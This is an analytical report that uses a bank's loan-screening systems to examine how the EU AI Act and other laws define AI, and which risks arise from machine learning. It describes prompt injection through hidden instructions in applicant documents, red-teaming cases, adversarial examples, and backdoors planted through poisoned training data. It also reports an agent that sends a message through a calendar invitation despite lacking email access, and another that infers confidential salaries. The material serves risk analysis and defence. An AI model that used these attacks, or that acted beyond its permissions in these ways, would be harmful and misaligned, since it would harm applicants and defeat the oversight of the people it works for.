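German banks and insurers raised the subject again in April 2026, on behalf of around 2,500 companies. *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), from the German Banking Industry Committee, reports indications that the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, might be reconsidering its view and extending the definition to common statistical methods. The banks and insurers want the Commission to confirm that the definition excludes stand-alone regression.

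One proposal is to look at the whole system and ask whether adaptive, data-driven or not fully traceable mechanisms materially shape its decisions. A scorecard with stable inputs selected by experts would not count as AI. A regression at the end of a pipeline could count if other software generates its inputs and developers retrain it regularly.

Judging the whole system makes sense, but "data-driven" covers more than the committee wants. One of its signs of AI is a method that alters the weighting of variables in a data-driven way, which every refit of a scorecard does. The committee would probably answer that people review and approve each refit, and that the scorecard then stays fixed. The committee also lists classical expert systems as non-AI, which contradicts the guidelines it is defending.

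The industry's practical arguments are better, but they only support giving scorecards lighter duties and don't show that a scorecard doesn't infer. Financial rules already require banks to validate, document and monitor their scorecards, so a second set of duties could add cost without much safety. Companies have also planned around the 2025 guidelines, and a logistic regression is less likely than a neural network to behave unexpectedly.

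ICCL reads the exclusion narrowly, based on a later paragraph of the guidelines that distinguishes adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently from adjustments to its decision-making model. ICCL argues that a regression that helps decide whether someone receives public benefits belongs to the second category and so remains within the Act. The same reasoning would cover a regression that helps decide who gets a loan. Shrishak makes the same argument.

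ICCL also argues from recital 12, under which AI goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and takes any one of the three to be enough. This argument seems stronger than the one from the paragraph about adjustments, which concerns systems that adjust themselves automatically. A scorecard doesn't do that between refits. But the program that fits it learns its coefficients from data, and recital 12 names machine learning as a technique that enables inference.

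ICCL has the better case on the text of the Act, but the banks have a respectable one based on the guidelines. A bank that treats its scorecard as ordinary software can cite the Commission's sentence, though a court could disregard it. The Commission could have removed the ambiguity when it formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025, but it kept all the passages that ICCL had criticised that February.

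The European Commission had another opportunity in May 2026, with its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft repeats Article 3(1), adds that not every automated decision-making system falls within the Act, and refers readers to the 2025 guidelines for the details. One of its examples of a high-risk use is an AI system that scores people on their payment behaviour and income to support consumer credit decisions. The example bank's regression uses the same kinds of input. But the system in the draft's example is already described as an AI system, so the example doesn't show whether a regression is one.

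The consultation on the draft closed in July, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the European Commission had not yet adopted a final version. The Commission's *AI Act* page still lists the 2025 guidelines as its guidance on scope. The Commission has issued neither the reinterpretation that German banks feared nor the confirmation they asked for.

The dispute matters less if the bank makes the regression one of the agent's tools, because the agent is AI under either reading. The draft also treats linked AI components, including those of agents, as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so splitting a loan agent into small modules would not take it out of the high-risk category.

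### The same systems under the US and OECD wordings

The US Congress defined AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now at 15 U.S.C. 9401. The definition's first sentence covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That sentence resembles the OECD's 2019 definition, and all three loan screens meet it. The second sentence describes AI systems as perceiving their environments, turning those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and using the models to formulate options.

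The hand-written rule qualifies only if that second sentence describes typical systems rather than setting a requirement, because no automated analysis produced the rule. The regression qualifies on either reading, because a fitting program turned records of past loans into a model and the statute has no exception for old or simple methods. It would fail only if a court took "perceive" to require more than reading the fields of a form. The agent qualifies too, because it recommends decisions. A chatbot that only drafts letters fits less easily, since the statute, unlike the EU Act, doesn't list content as an output.

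The OECD's current wording requires a system to infer how to generate outputs, as the EU Act does, but it says that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. The wording does not exclude the regression. The definition itself also has no exclusion like recital 12's for rules that people wrote. An official who understood "infer" in the ISO sense could count the hand-written rule as AI, while one who followed the Commission's emphasis on "how" would not.

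| Loan screen | EU Act, industry's reading | EU Act, ICCL's reading | US statute | OECD wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Not AI | Not AI | Depends on whether the second sentence is a requirement | Depends on the meaning of "infer" |
| Regression | Not AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Loan agent | AI | AI | AI | AI |

A bank with customers in the US and the EU could therefore use a scorecard that counts as AI under the 2020 US statute but, if the industry is right, not under EU law. The consequences are less serious in the US, because the statute mainly organises federal research and gives a private lender no duties for its scorecard. The OECD's definition isn't law, although legislatures borrow from it.

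### Two cases before the Court of Justice

National courts can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has done so in two cases that involve the AI Act, but neither focuses on Article 3(1).

In C-806/24, a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argues that the company's automatic fee calculation falls under Article 86(1), which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the Bulgarian court referred 17 questions in November 2024. These include whether the company must explain which algorithm produces its invoices, whether a court can demand the source code, and whether the customer can insist on human review. Others concern consumer law and legal costs.

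The definition still matters because Article 86(1) can apply only if the billing software is AI. If the software only multiplies usage by a tariff, recital 12 excludes it, just as it excludes the hand-written loan rule. The customer treats automation as if it were AI, although the Act covers only some automated systems.

C-245/25 is a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers. A court expert wrote a report using software that, in the referring court's words, "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The "or" again joins two categories that Article 3(1) separates. The first of the ten questions is whether such software is a high-risk AI system when it assists an expert whose report the court will rely on. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* notes that on a literal reading it is not, because the relevant category covers software for judicial authorities, not experts.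 The judges could answer on that ground without ruling on the definition of AI.

EU Law Radar also compares the case with an earlier judgment on credit scores, C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The Court held under data protection law that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. That test doesn't depend on whether the score came from AI, so an applicant who is refused a loan because of a regression score may have rights under data protection law even if the industry wins the argument about Article 3(1).

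Both references may fail before the judges reach any of this. Smith (2026) argues in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither can yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. That article was not due to apply until August 2026, well after the Bulgarian court sent its questions, and in the insurers' case the referring court asks whether it may refer questions about provisions that don't yet apply. The Court of Justice has already rejected a later reference in a case between the telecoms company and the same customer as manifestly inadmissible because it lacked sufficient information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). Inside Global Tech expected a judgment in C-806/24 by mid-2026, but none seems to have appeared, and EU Law Radar lists C-245/25 as pending.

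## Testing whether a risk comes from learning

To find out where a system's risks come from, a bank has to list the system's parts and then work out which part causes each risk. Deciding whether the system is AI under the law doesn't show this.

### Listing the parts

Sun and colleagues draw a boundary between model and system that a non-specialist can apply. Apart from its architecture, the AI model includes only system components that consist of trained parameters.

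| Part of the loan agent | In the AI model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Training set them |
| Adapter, a small set of extra parameters that fits a rented model to the bank's work | Yes | It is trained and useless on its own |
| The underwriter's prompt | No | A person wrote it as text |
| Temperature, which controls how much chance affects the wording | No | It is a setting |
| Lending policies and old cases that the agent looks up | No | They are data, not parameters |
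| The line of code that blocks loans above 5,000 euros | No | It is programmed |
| A trained filter for suspicious documents | Probably a second model | It has its own parameters and can work alone |
| A tool that queries a credit agency | No | It has no part in the model's calculations |

The last two rows are less certain. Sun and colleagues count trained filters as part of a model only in some cases, and they leave open whether an agent's tools belong to the system. The bank should still list the tools and the agent's permissions to use them.

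Suppliers' labels don't reliably show where a model ends and the system around it begins. Companies often sell a model with filters and a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's messages) and call the whole package a model. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has used the term "system card" since GPT-4. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes the product's filters as well as the model.

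The boundary matters most when different companies control different parts of a system. The developers of AlienChat, a Chinese companion app, had connected it to another company's language model, and they argued that any ability to write sexual content came with that model. The court looked at what the developers controlled, including the system prompt, the safety settings and the design of the conversations, and found that they could largely control and predict the output, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026). The defence said the developers had changed the prompt only to make the characters livelier and more human.

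El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026) reported that some users had complained that the app often steered conversations towards explicit content. Police took 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users, so the content was routine. But the figures can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. A more direct test would send the same messages to the same model with a neutral prompt and compare the replies. On 3 December 2026 an appeal court in Shanghai added dissemination to the offence of producing obscene material and left the prison sentences of four years and 18 months unchanged, according to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

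The verdict settles who was responsible, but the risk is still not an ordinary computing risk, because a prompt can have this effect only on a component that has learned to follow written instructions. A part outside the model can therefore do harm through it.

The case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, shows how the boundary between a model and its surrounding system can affect a remedy. Clearview's algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and by 2024 its database covered more than 50 billion images. The trained algorithm is the model, and the stored lists are data in the surrounding system. Under a US settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview may not give most private organisations access to the database, but it may still sell the algorithm on its own. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia decided that the stored lists were biometric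 data about identifiable people, and Clearview cannot operate there. Sun and colleagues accept that their boundary can't settle that legal question, only clarify which part each authority was regulating.

Some parts are also much easier to correct than others. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had trained it on personal data. It returned after OpenAI gave users more information and rights, but the company didn't say publicly whether it had removed the data from the model. If the loan agent looks up an applicant's file in a database, the bank can delete the file and confirm that it is gone, but it has no equally certain way to remove the file from a model's weights.

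### Three questions

Once the bank has listed the parts, it can ask three questions about each risk:

1. Would the risk remain if an ordinarily competent hand-written program did the job with the same inputs and permissions?
2. Can someone locate the defect in code, configuration or hardware, or does it lie only in the data, the objective or the weights?
3. Can someone patch the defect and check the repair?

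This working procedure combines criteria from the literature and is not a standard. Nobody has measured how often two assessors using it would reach the same answers.

The first question builds on a 2021 submission to NIST by Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci, *Response to "Request for Information"*. They recommended presuming that AI risks are extensions of older digital risks unless someone proves otherwise. NIST would first try to repair its existing guidance and write new guidance only if that failed. They also thought some features of AI merely compound existing risks by changing their scale or scope, which is close to our idea of an amplified risk.

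The hand-written program in the first question must have the same access as the learned system and be ordinarily competent. A hand-written program with access to the bank's payment system can also send money to the wrong account. If the bank compared its agent with a program that lacked this access, it would blame learning for a danger that comes from the permission. Competence matters because almost every risk would seem to come from learning if the program were perfect, and almost none would if it were careless.

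*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses, describes an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. An eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of the small pieces of text that the services sent. A hand-written program that sent its replies word by word would leak information in much the same way. The attack used no weakness in the model, and the fix was to send the data more safely.

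For the second question, the kind of evidence that reveals a defect helps to locate it. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a security scanner that treats an agent as four layers. The scanner can often find flaws in the infrastructure by checking a program's version against a list of known problems, using 1,443 rules that cover 75 software components. Finding flaws in the tools requires a person or program that can understand what the code does. Weaknesses in the agent's behaviour appear only when a tester interacts with it. A single trial of the model itself shows little, so the tester has to make many attempts and count how often an attack succeeds.

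A defect that can be identified by checking a version number is in ordinary software, while one that can be measured only as a failure rate over many trials is probably in a learned component. This test can mislead, because some programming bugs depend on the exact timing of two processes and also appear only occasionally. It can also mislead when a tool's written description contains hidden instructions, because the text is stored in an ordinary file but does harm only because a model reads it.

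Sometimes a defect is in a different place from its cause. Suppose a bug in the bank's data-preparation code labels some repaid loans as defaults. An engineer can find and correct the faulty line, but the decisions won't change until the analysts refit the regression, because the defect is now in the coefficients.

On the third question, Microsoft's team gives two contrasting examples. In the first, it found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, in an AI video service. An attacker could reach internal systems through the service by uploading a specially made video. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network, and a tester could confirm the repair by uploading the same video again. In the second example, the team hid instructions in documents to make models reveal private data. It recommends checking inputs and training models to give some instructions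 priority over others, but says these measures can only reduce the risk. It advises developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output.

Checking a repair to a model is also harder. When the team tested an image generator for gender bias, it ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand, because one picture of a male boss would not show bias. A successful repair would change the proportion of men and women in the pictures, but that change might not hold for other prompts.

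The first question separates the three kinds of risk defined earlier. If a hand-written program replaced the learned system, a general risk would remain about as large, an amplified risk would shrink, and a learning-specific risk would largely disappear. The other two questions can change a risk's classification from general to amplified, if learning makes its defect harder to find or repair. When the answers conflict, the first is usually the basis for choosing between general and learning-specific, while the other two show who has to do the repair. The mislabelled loans are a learning-specific risk because the hand-written rule never uses those labels, yet the repair starts with a programmer.

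### Six risks of the loan agent

| Risk | Would it remain with a hand-written program? | Where is the defect? | Can the bank repair it and check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outdated document-reading library lets an attacker into internal systems | Yes, about as large | Code | Yes, by updating and retesting | General |
| One step records an amount in cents and the next reads it as euros | Yes, about as large | Prompt or data format | Yes, if code converts the amount | General |
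| The agent can pay out loans although its job is only to recommend | Yes, but smaller | Permissions | Yes, by removing the permission | Amplified |
| Interest rates rise, but the agent still judges borrowers by earlier conditions | Yes, but easier to notice and correct | Mostly data and weights | Partly, by retraining and testing | Amplified |
| An applicant's document contains hidden instructions to approve the loan | Largely disappears | Weights | It can only reduce the risk | Learning-specific |
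| The agent combines files it is allowed to read and infers that an applicant is ill | Largely disappears | Objective and weights | Only partly | Learning-specific |

The third risk is smaller with a hand-written program because the program takes only the actions its programmers wrote. It could pay out a loan by mistake, but it wouldn't look for a new way to use the permission.

The last row adapts an example from Anthropic (2026), in which an agent without access to the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters, all of which it has permission to read. A hand-written program with the same permissions would combine only the records its programmers had told it to combine.

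The results don't show how dangerous each risk is, and the outdated library may well be the most dangerous of the six. The risks can also interact, so an ordinary security measure can limit the damage from a learning-specific risk without removing its cause. For example, if the bank removes the system's permission to pay out loans, hidden instructions can still corrupt a recommendation but can't move money.

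### Comparing the results with NIST's list

Appendix B of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists 14 risks as "new or increased" compared with traditional software. The three questions divide them roughly as follows.

| Result | Entries in Appendix B |
|---|---|
| Learning-specific | Data that don't represent the intended use, or have no reliable correct answers; dependence on large amounts of training data; changes during training that alter performance; uncertainty and bias from pre-trained models; unpredictable failures of large pre-trained models |
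| Amplified | Training data that become outdated; more frequent maintenance; opacity and poor reproducibility; weak standards for testing and documentation; difficulty in deciding what to test; side effects that are hard to predict or detect |
| True of any complex software | Scale and complexity; privacy risks from combining data; the cost and environmental impact of computing |

Five entries pass the test as specific to learning. Another six describe problems that large hand-written programs also have, to a lesser degree. For example, the bank's written rule can also become outdated, because an income limit of 3,000 euros is worth less after years of inflation. But the limit is easy to read and change, whereas outdated patterns in a model's weights are harder to find.

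The three remaining entries have little to do with learning. A bank's payment software can be very complex without any learned component, and a database that joins records from several sources raises the privacy risk that NIST describes. Computing cost is harder to classify. A hand-written loan rule uses hardly any electricity, so replacing the learned component with one would remove most of the cost. But the cost is not a defect that someone could locate or patch, and a large weather simulation is also expensive because of the amount of computation it requires.

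This doesn't make the appendix wrong, since NIST claimed only that the risks were new or increased. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) supported the draft appendix's claim that some AI risks need particular approaches. The researchers drew attention to the entry on emergent properties, which are abilities or behaviours that appear in large models without anyone having built them in. These are among the clearest cases of a risk specific to learning. The researchers also agreed with NIST that the risks of any software apply to AI.

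NIST separated the groups more sharply in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It named flaws in login systems and memory management as risks that agents share with other software, and asked instead about "novel risks" from the models inside agents. These were attacks through hostile data, backdoors planted in models, and harm caused by models that nobody has tampered with. NIST also asked how patching an agent differs from patching traditional software. The request drew more than 80 substantive comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

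The backdoors on this list are not learning-specific under the first question, because programmers have long been able to hide them in ordinary software. They are better described as an amplified risk, since an inspector can in principle find a backdoor in ordinary software by reading the code, whereas a backdoor in a model is spread over weights that nobody can read in that way.

### When no hand-written substitute exists

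For many tasks, nobody can write the program that the first question requires. The bank could replace its regression with a rule, but no programmer could write rules that understand free-form letters as well as a language model does. The bank could instead compare the agent with the process it would otherwise use, such as applying written rules to a form with fixed fields. Hidden instructions would have almost no effect on that process, but it couldn't handle letters, so the comparison changes the job as well as the method.

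The privacy risk of face recognition comes from the task itself, though it is easy to blame on learning. If somebody could write an equally accurate face-matching program by hand, Clearview's database would threaten privacy just as much. But nobody knows whether such a program would also make the strange mistakes that learned ones make.

This objection rules out a confident answer to the first question when only learned components can do the job. It doesn't affect the other two questions, because an engineer can look for a defect and try to repair it without imagining another program.

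### Evasion before machine learning

Another objection is that people evaded hand-written programs too. Spammers used spellings like "fr3e m0ney" to get past hand-written filters that blocked phrases like "free money". Evasion in general is therefore an amplified risk, not a learning-specific one.

Administrators repair hand-written and learned filters differently. The administrator of a hand-written filter can see why the message got through, add the new spelling and confirm that the filter now blocks it. With a learned filter, the administrator has to add examples, retrain it and then check whether other messages have started to get through. Very small changes to an input can also make a learned component produce the wrong output. Neither repair is final, because spammers will try something else.

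Data poisoning is a better candidate for a risk specific to learning, because a filter with hand-written rules has no training data to tamper with. But systems that don't learn have a similar, older risk, since people can send false reports to a service that automatically blocks any sender whom enough users report.

### Ordinary violations of security goals

Some researchers think the mechanism matters less than the outcome. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe this view and its opposite in *“Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features”*. On the outcome view, a flaw is a vulnerability if it violates a security goal such as keeping data confidential, so a command that leaks customers' data counts whether the attacker exploited a database query or a language model.

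For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a flaw comes from learning. An applicant whose loan file leaks suffers the same harm either way, and the bank can decide how serious the leak is and whom to notify without knowing the source. But the bank also has to fix the flaw, and how it can do that depends on the source. Programmers can protect a database query by passing the applicant's text separately from the command, and a test can confirm that the database no longer treats the text as a command. Nobody has an equally reliable method for a language model. OpenAI left model safety issues out of its bug bounty programme for a similar reason, saying that they can't be "fixed directly".

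Anthropic adds that some harmful actions violate none of the usual security goals. It argues that the agent which worked out salaries didn't technically breach confidentiality, because it was allowed to read every document. A defender of the outcome view could reply that the salaries were confidential and the permissions were too loose. That seems reasonable for salaries, but it would require the bank to foresee everything an agent could infer from the files it can read.

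### A difference of kind or of degree

Grotto and colleagues' presumption suggests that most differences between AI risks and older risks are of degree. In Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Grotto points out that bias was a risk in credit scoring long before lenders used AI. Piao and colleagues note that conventional computers are also too complex to secure completely. Microsoft's team expects prompt injection to follow the same course as buffer overflows, an old type of flaw in which data spill into neighbouring memory. Programmers never eliminated these flaws, but layered defences and safer design now prevent most of the damage.

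Anthropic argues that some risks from AI agents differ in kind from those of traditional software. It says NIST's security guidance assumes that harm comes either from an attacker or from a person who misuses the system. The guidance has no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still causes harm that nobody intended. Anthropic says this category barely existed for traditional software, which doesn't pursue objectives.

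Anthropic's examples aren't equally convincing. In one, a user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The agent deletes both groups, but the user meant only the emails that were in both. Hand-written programs can also misinterpret ambiguous requests, though they often avoid the problem by making users choose from fixed options. In another example, an agent without access to email sends a message by editing a calendar invitation. This is better evidence for Anthropic's view because no programmer wrote the step that caused the trouble.

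The harms of learned systems mostly differ in degree from those of older software, since leaked data and wrongly refused loans are old problems. The stronger argument for a difference in kind is that when a learned system fails, there is sometimes no faulty instruction to correct. This depends on how much the component has learned, since the regression's defects are almost as easy to find as those of a written rule.

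Grotto and colleagues' presumption is therefore a sensible starting point, provided the bank drops it when the old repair doesn't work. If the bank treated hidden instructions exactly like a database attack, it might install one filter and consider the problem solved. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* warns that many discussions of generative AI security make the opposite mistake and overlook existing vulnerabilities. The flaw in the video service, for example, needed only a software update.

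## Errors and attacks that exploit what a model has learned

A software update fixed the problem at the video service, but no such update exists for a fault that training has put into a model's weights. These faults can cause harm by accident when the cases a model handles no longer resemble its training data. Attackers can also exploit them by altering an input, tampering with the training data or extracting private records from the model. Ordinary software has older versions of all these problems, so this section focuses on what learning changes about them.

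### When the cases change

Suppose the bank trains a classifier to flag forged payslips. In tests it flags 90 of every 100 forgeries (a sensitivity of 90%) and passes 95 of every 100 genuine payslips (a specificity of 95%). The test documents came from a broker whose customers forged one payslip in ten. The bank then uses the classifier in its own branches, where customers forge one in a hundred.

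| Per 10,000 payslips | Broker | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |

Staff now find that more than five in six alarms are false, although nobody has changed the code, the weights or the alarm threshold. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Programmers have long protected software by rejecting inputs of the wrong type or outside a sensible range. Those checks don't detect the shift here, because each payslip is an acceptable input and only the mix of payslips has changed.

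A hand-written rule with the same error rates would have the same problem, so this part of it isn't specific to learning. The bank can also correct for it without retraining the classifier. The odds of forgery have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, so the bank can divide the odds the classifier gives each payslip by 11. For a payslip rated 50% likely to be forged, the corrected probability is about 8%.

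The correction works only if forged and genuine payslips still look like those in the training data. A hand-written check might subtract tax from gross pay and compare the result with net pay, a test that makes sense in any branch. But the classifier relies on whatever features distinguished the broker's forgeries, perhaps a typeface that one forger used.

A model can lose accuracy when it is used in a different hospital from those it was trained on. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied a neural network trained on US intensive care records to 40,132 admissions in Berlin, without retraining it. Every hour, the network estimated the risk that a patient would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. The researchers measured how well it ranked the hours shortly before sepsis above other hours, on a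 scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.84 on US patients and 0.67 in Berlin.

This score doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, so the network had become worse at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. Some of the drop may come from the labels, though, because the Berlin records had no microbiology results and the researchers had to infer infection from at least three days of antibiotics. The inputs may also have contributed. The network received a marker for every missing measurement, and these markers can reflect one hospital's habits in ordering tests.

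A model with a lower score can still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) studied a purchased model in two children's emergency departments, where about one visit in 300 involved sepsis. The model performed worse than its vendor had reported, but children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner once the alerts began. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospitals may have helped.

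Users can detect a shift by repeatedly testing the model on local cases and tracking how many of its alarms prove correct. During the COVID-19 pandemic, alerts from one hospital's sepsis model more than doubled, and the hospital shut the model down. Retraining on recent cases can restore accuracy, but a lender may wait years to learn which new loans default.

### Features that work only in the training data

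Training favours any feature that predicts the answer in the data, even one that has nothing to do with the task. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Relying on one resembles specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. An ordinary test wouldn't expose this because the test pictures come from the same clinics and have the same ink.

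A test at a second hospital may also miss a shortcut if it reports only an average. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to separate chest X-rays with a medical finding from those without one. They used four collections of images for training and a fifth, from another hospital system, for the final test. Overall, models that did better on data from those four collections also did better on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.86. But the team used an algorithm to select 55,000 of the 71,433 new images, about three quarters, on which models that did better on the first four collections tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60.

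An algorithm that searches for a reversed pattern might find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and checked the result on another. Images that were simply hard for most models didn't show the reversal. The selected images also shared medical features, with models that were better overall doing worse on patients with an enlarged heart region or conditions of the lining around the lungs. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes one way a shortcut could cause such failures. A model might link a disease to an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays, then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking.

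Developers can weaken a shortcut by giving more weight to training examples that contradict it, if they can identify those examples. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds them by slightly altering every training input once the model is trained. Predictions that rely on the shortcut mostly stay the same, while predictions for the exceptions often change, because the model has fitted the exceptions one by one. Kumar tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background usually, but not always, matches the kind of bird. Rebalancing the data raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Developers who knew every picture's group could reach 85.8%.

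Such repairs can appear more effective than they are. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), corrected models did much better on the data used to choose among them than in the final test. For most of the datasets, the selection data had only two examples of each minority group, so a model could get both right by luck. A model may also replace a blocked shortcut with another. Researchers at Dartmouth Health showed that an algorithm could seem to tell from knee X-rays whether people drank beer, and found that it could also predict the year of an X-ray. When they blocked one such clue, the algorithm began using another that it had previously ignored.

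Sometimes the training data don't determine which features a model will use. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that test equally well but behave differently in use. Training a neural network twice may produce models that make different decisions, because training starts from random numbers, whereas the hand-written loan rule makes the same decisions each time a programmer compiles it.

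Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured the effect with 1,500 models for medical images. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could distinguish only two of the models from the best in their group. Yet the models in a group disagreed on 1.2% of the samples in the most stable combination, which classified blood cells, and on about 50% in the least stable, which used breast ultrasounds. A sample counted as a disagreement if even one of the 50 models differed from the rest, so two randomly chosen models would disagree much less often, but some patients' results still depended on the random starting weights.

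Variation between training runs makes it harder to judge a supplier's claim that a new model beats an old one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes including this variation when estimating how often such claims are false. For clinical use, Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models and passing a case to a doctor when the models disagree. This catches results that vary arbitrarily between models but misses any error they all share.

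### Changes too small to notice

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The simplest case needs only a score that adds up weighted inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each product then rises by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the 1,000 products together raise the score by 1. In general, if the attacker can change each input by at most ε, the score can move by up to ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score.

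If this score is put into the same formula as the bank's regression, a move from −1 to 0 raises the probability from 27% to 50%. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.03, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. A tester who adds random noise would therefore wrongly conclude that the model is stable. The bank's regression is safer in this respect because it has only two inputs. An applicant who overstates monthly income by 10 euros moves its score by 0.005.

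A neural network behaves almost linearly over very small changes to its input. An attacker who has the weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the model's error, and then change every value slightly in that direction. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists this technique, called the fast gradient sign method, along with several others, including one that repeats the step and one that changes a single pixel. Attackers without the weights can send many slightly different inputs and watch the outputs.

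RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defences on small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. The attack may change each number by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An undefended network classifies 94.78% of the ordinary photographs correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones, so its accuracy on ordinary photographs does not indicate how it performs under attack.

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer's program searches for a small change that makes the model fail on an example, then trains the model to classify the altered example correctly. One such defence, published in 2018, keeps 44.04% accuracy under attack. In April 2026 the highest-scoring defence, published in 2024, kept 73.71%, so the attack still makes the model misclassify about one in five photographs that it would otherwise get right. Three other published defences keep less than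 0.3%, presumably because their inventors had tested them only against weaker attacks. These scores do not cover attacks that exceed the limit, such as rotating the photograph.

Defended models also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 of them with undefended models across four tests. The most robust model in each test was 4.0 to 21.0 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model of its time. That gap overstates the accuracy lost to the defence, because some of it comes from the undefended models' better architectures. Where Bunzel could compare models with exactly the same architecture, the average loss was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

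People evaded hand-written filters too, and administrators could respond by listing the new spellings in spam. The bank can't do the same for changes to a scanned payslip, because the attacker can calculate a different pattern for every document. Its cheapest protection may be to confirm the salary with the employer instead of relying on the picture. Prompt injection differs from this attack because the attacker's text works as an instruction.

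### Poisoned training data

In conventional supply-chain tampering, an attacker inserts malicious code into a software library before customers install it. Comparing the library with a clean copy can reveal the added code. Data poisoning changes what a model learns by tampering with its training data, so it adds no code for such a comparison to find.

Suppose the bank's regression also uses each borrower's employer as an input, and someone adds 250 invented loans to the bank's history, all repaid by borrowers who work for the same fictitious company. At the next refit, the fitting code works as intended and gives that company a favourable weight. Neither this code nor the code that screens applicants has been altered, and the learned numbers change at every refit anyway.

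In the regression, an analyst might still notice an odd weight labelled with the company's name, but a neural network's weights have no such labels. Comparing them with those of a clean copy doesn't help much, since two clean training runs also end with different weights. The poisoning may have created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

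Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned data an attacker would need. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to install a harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed to install it, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

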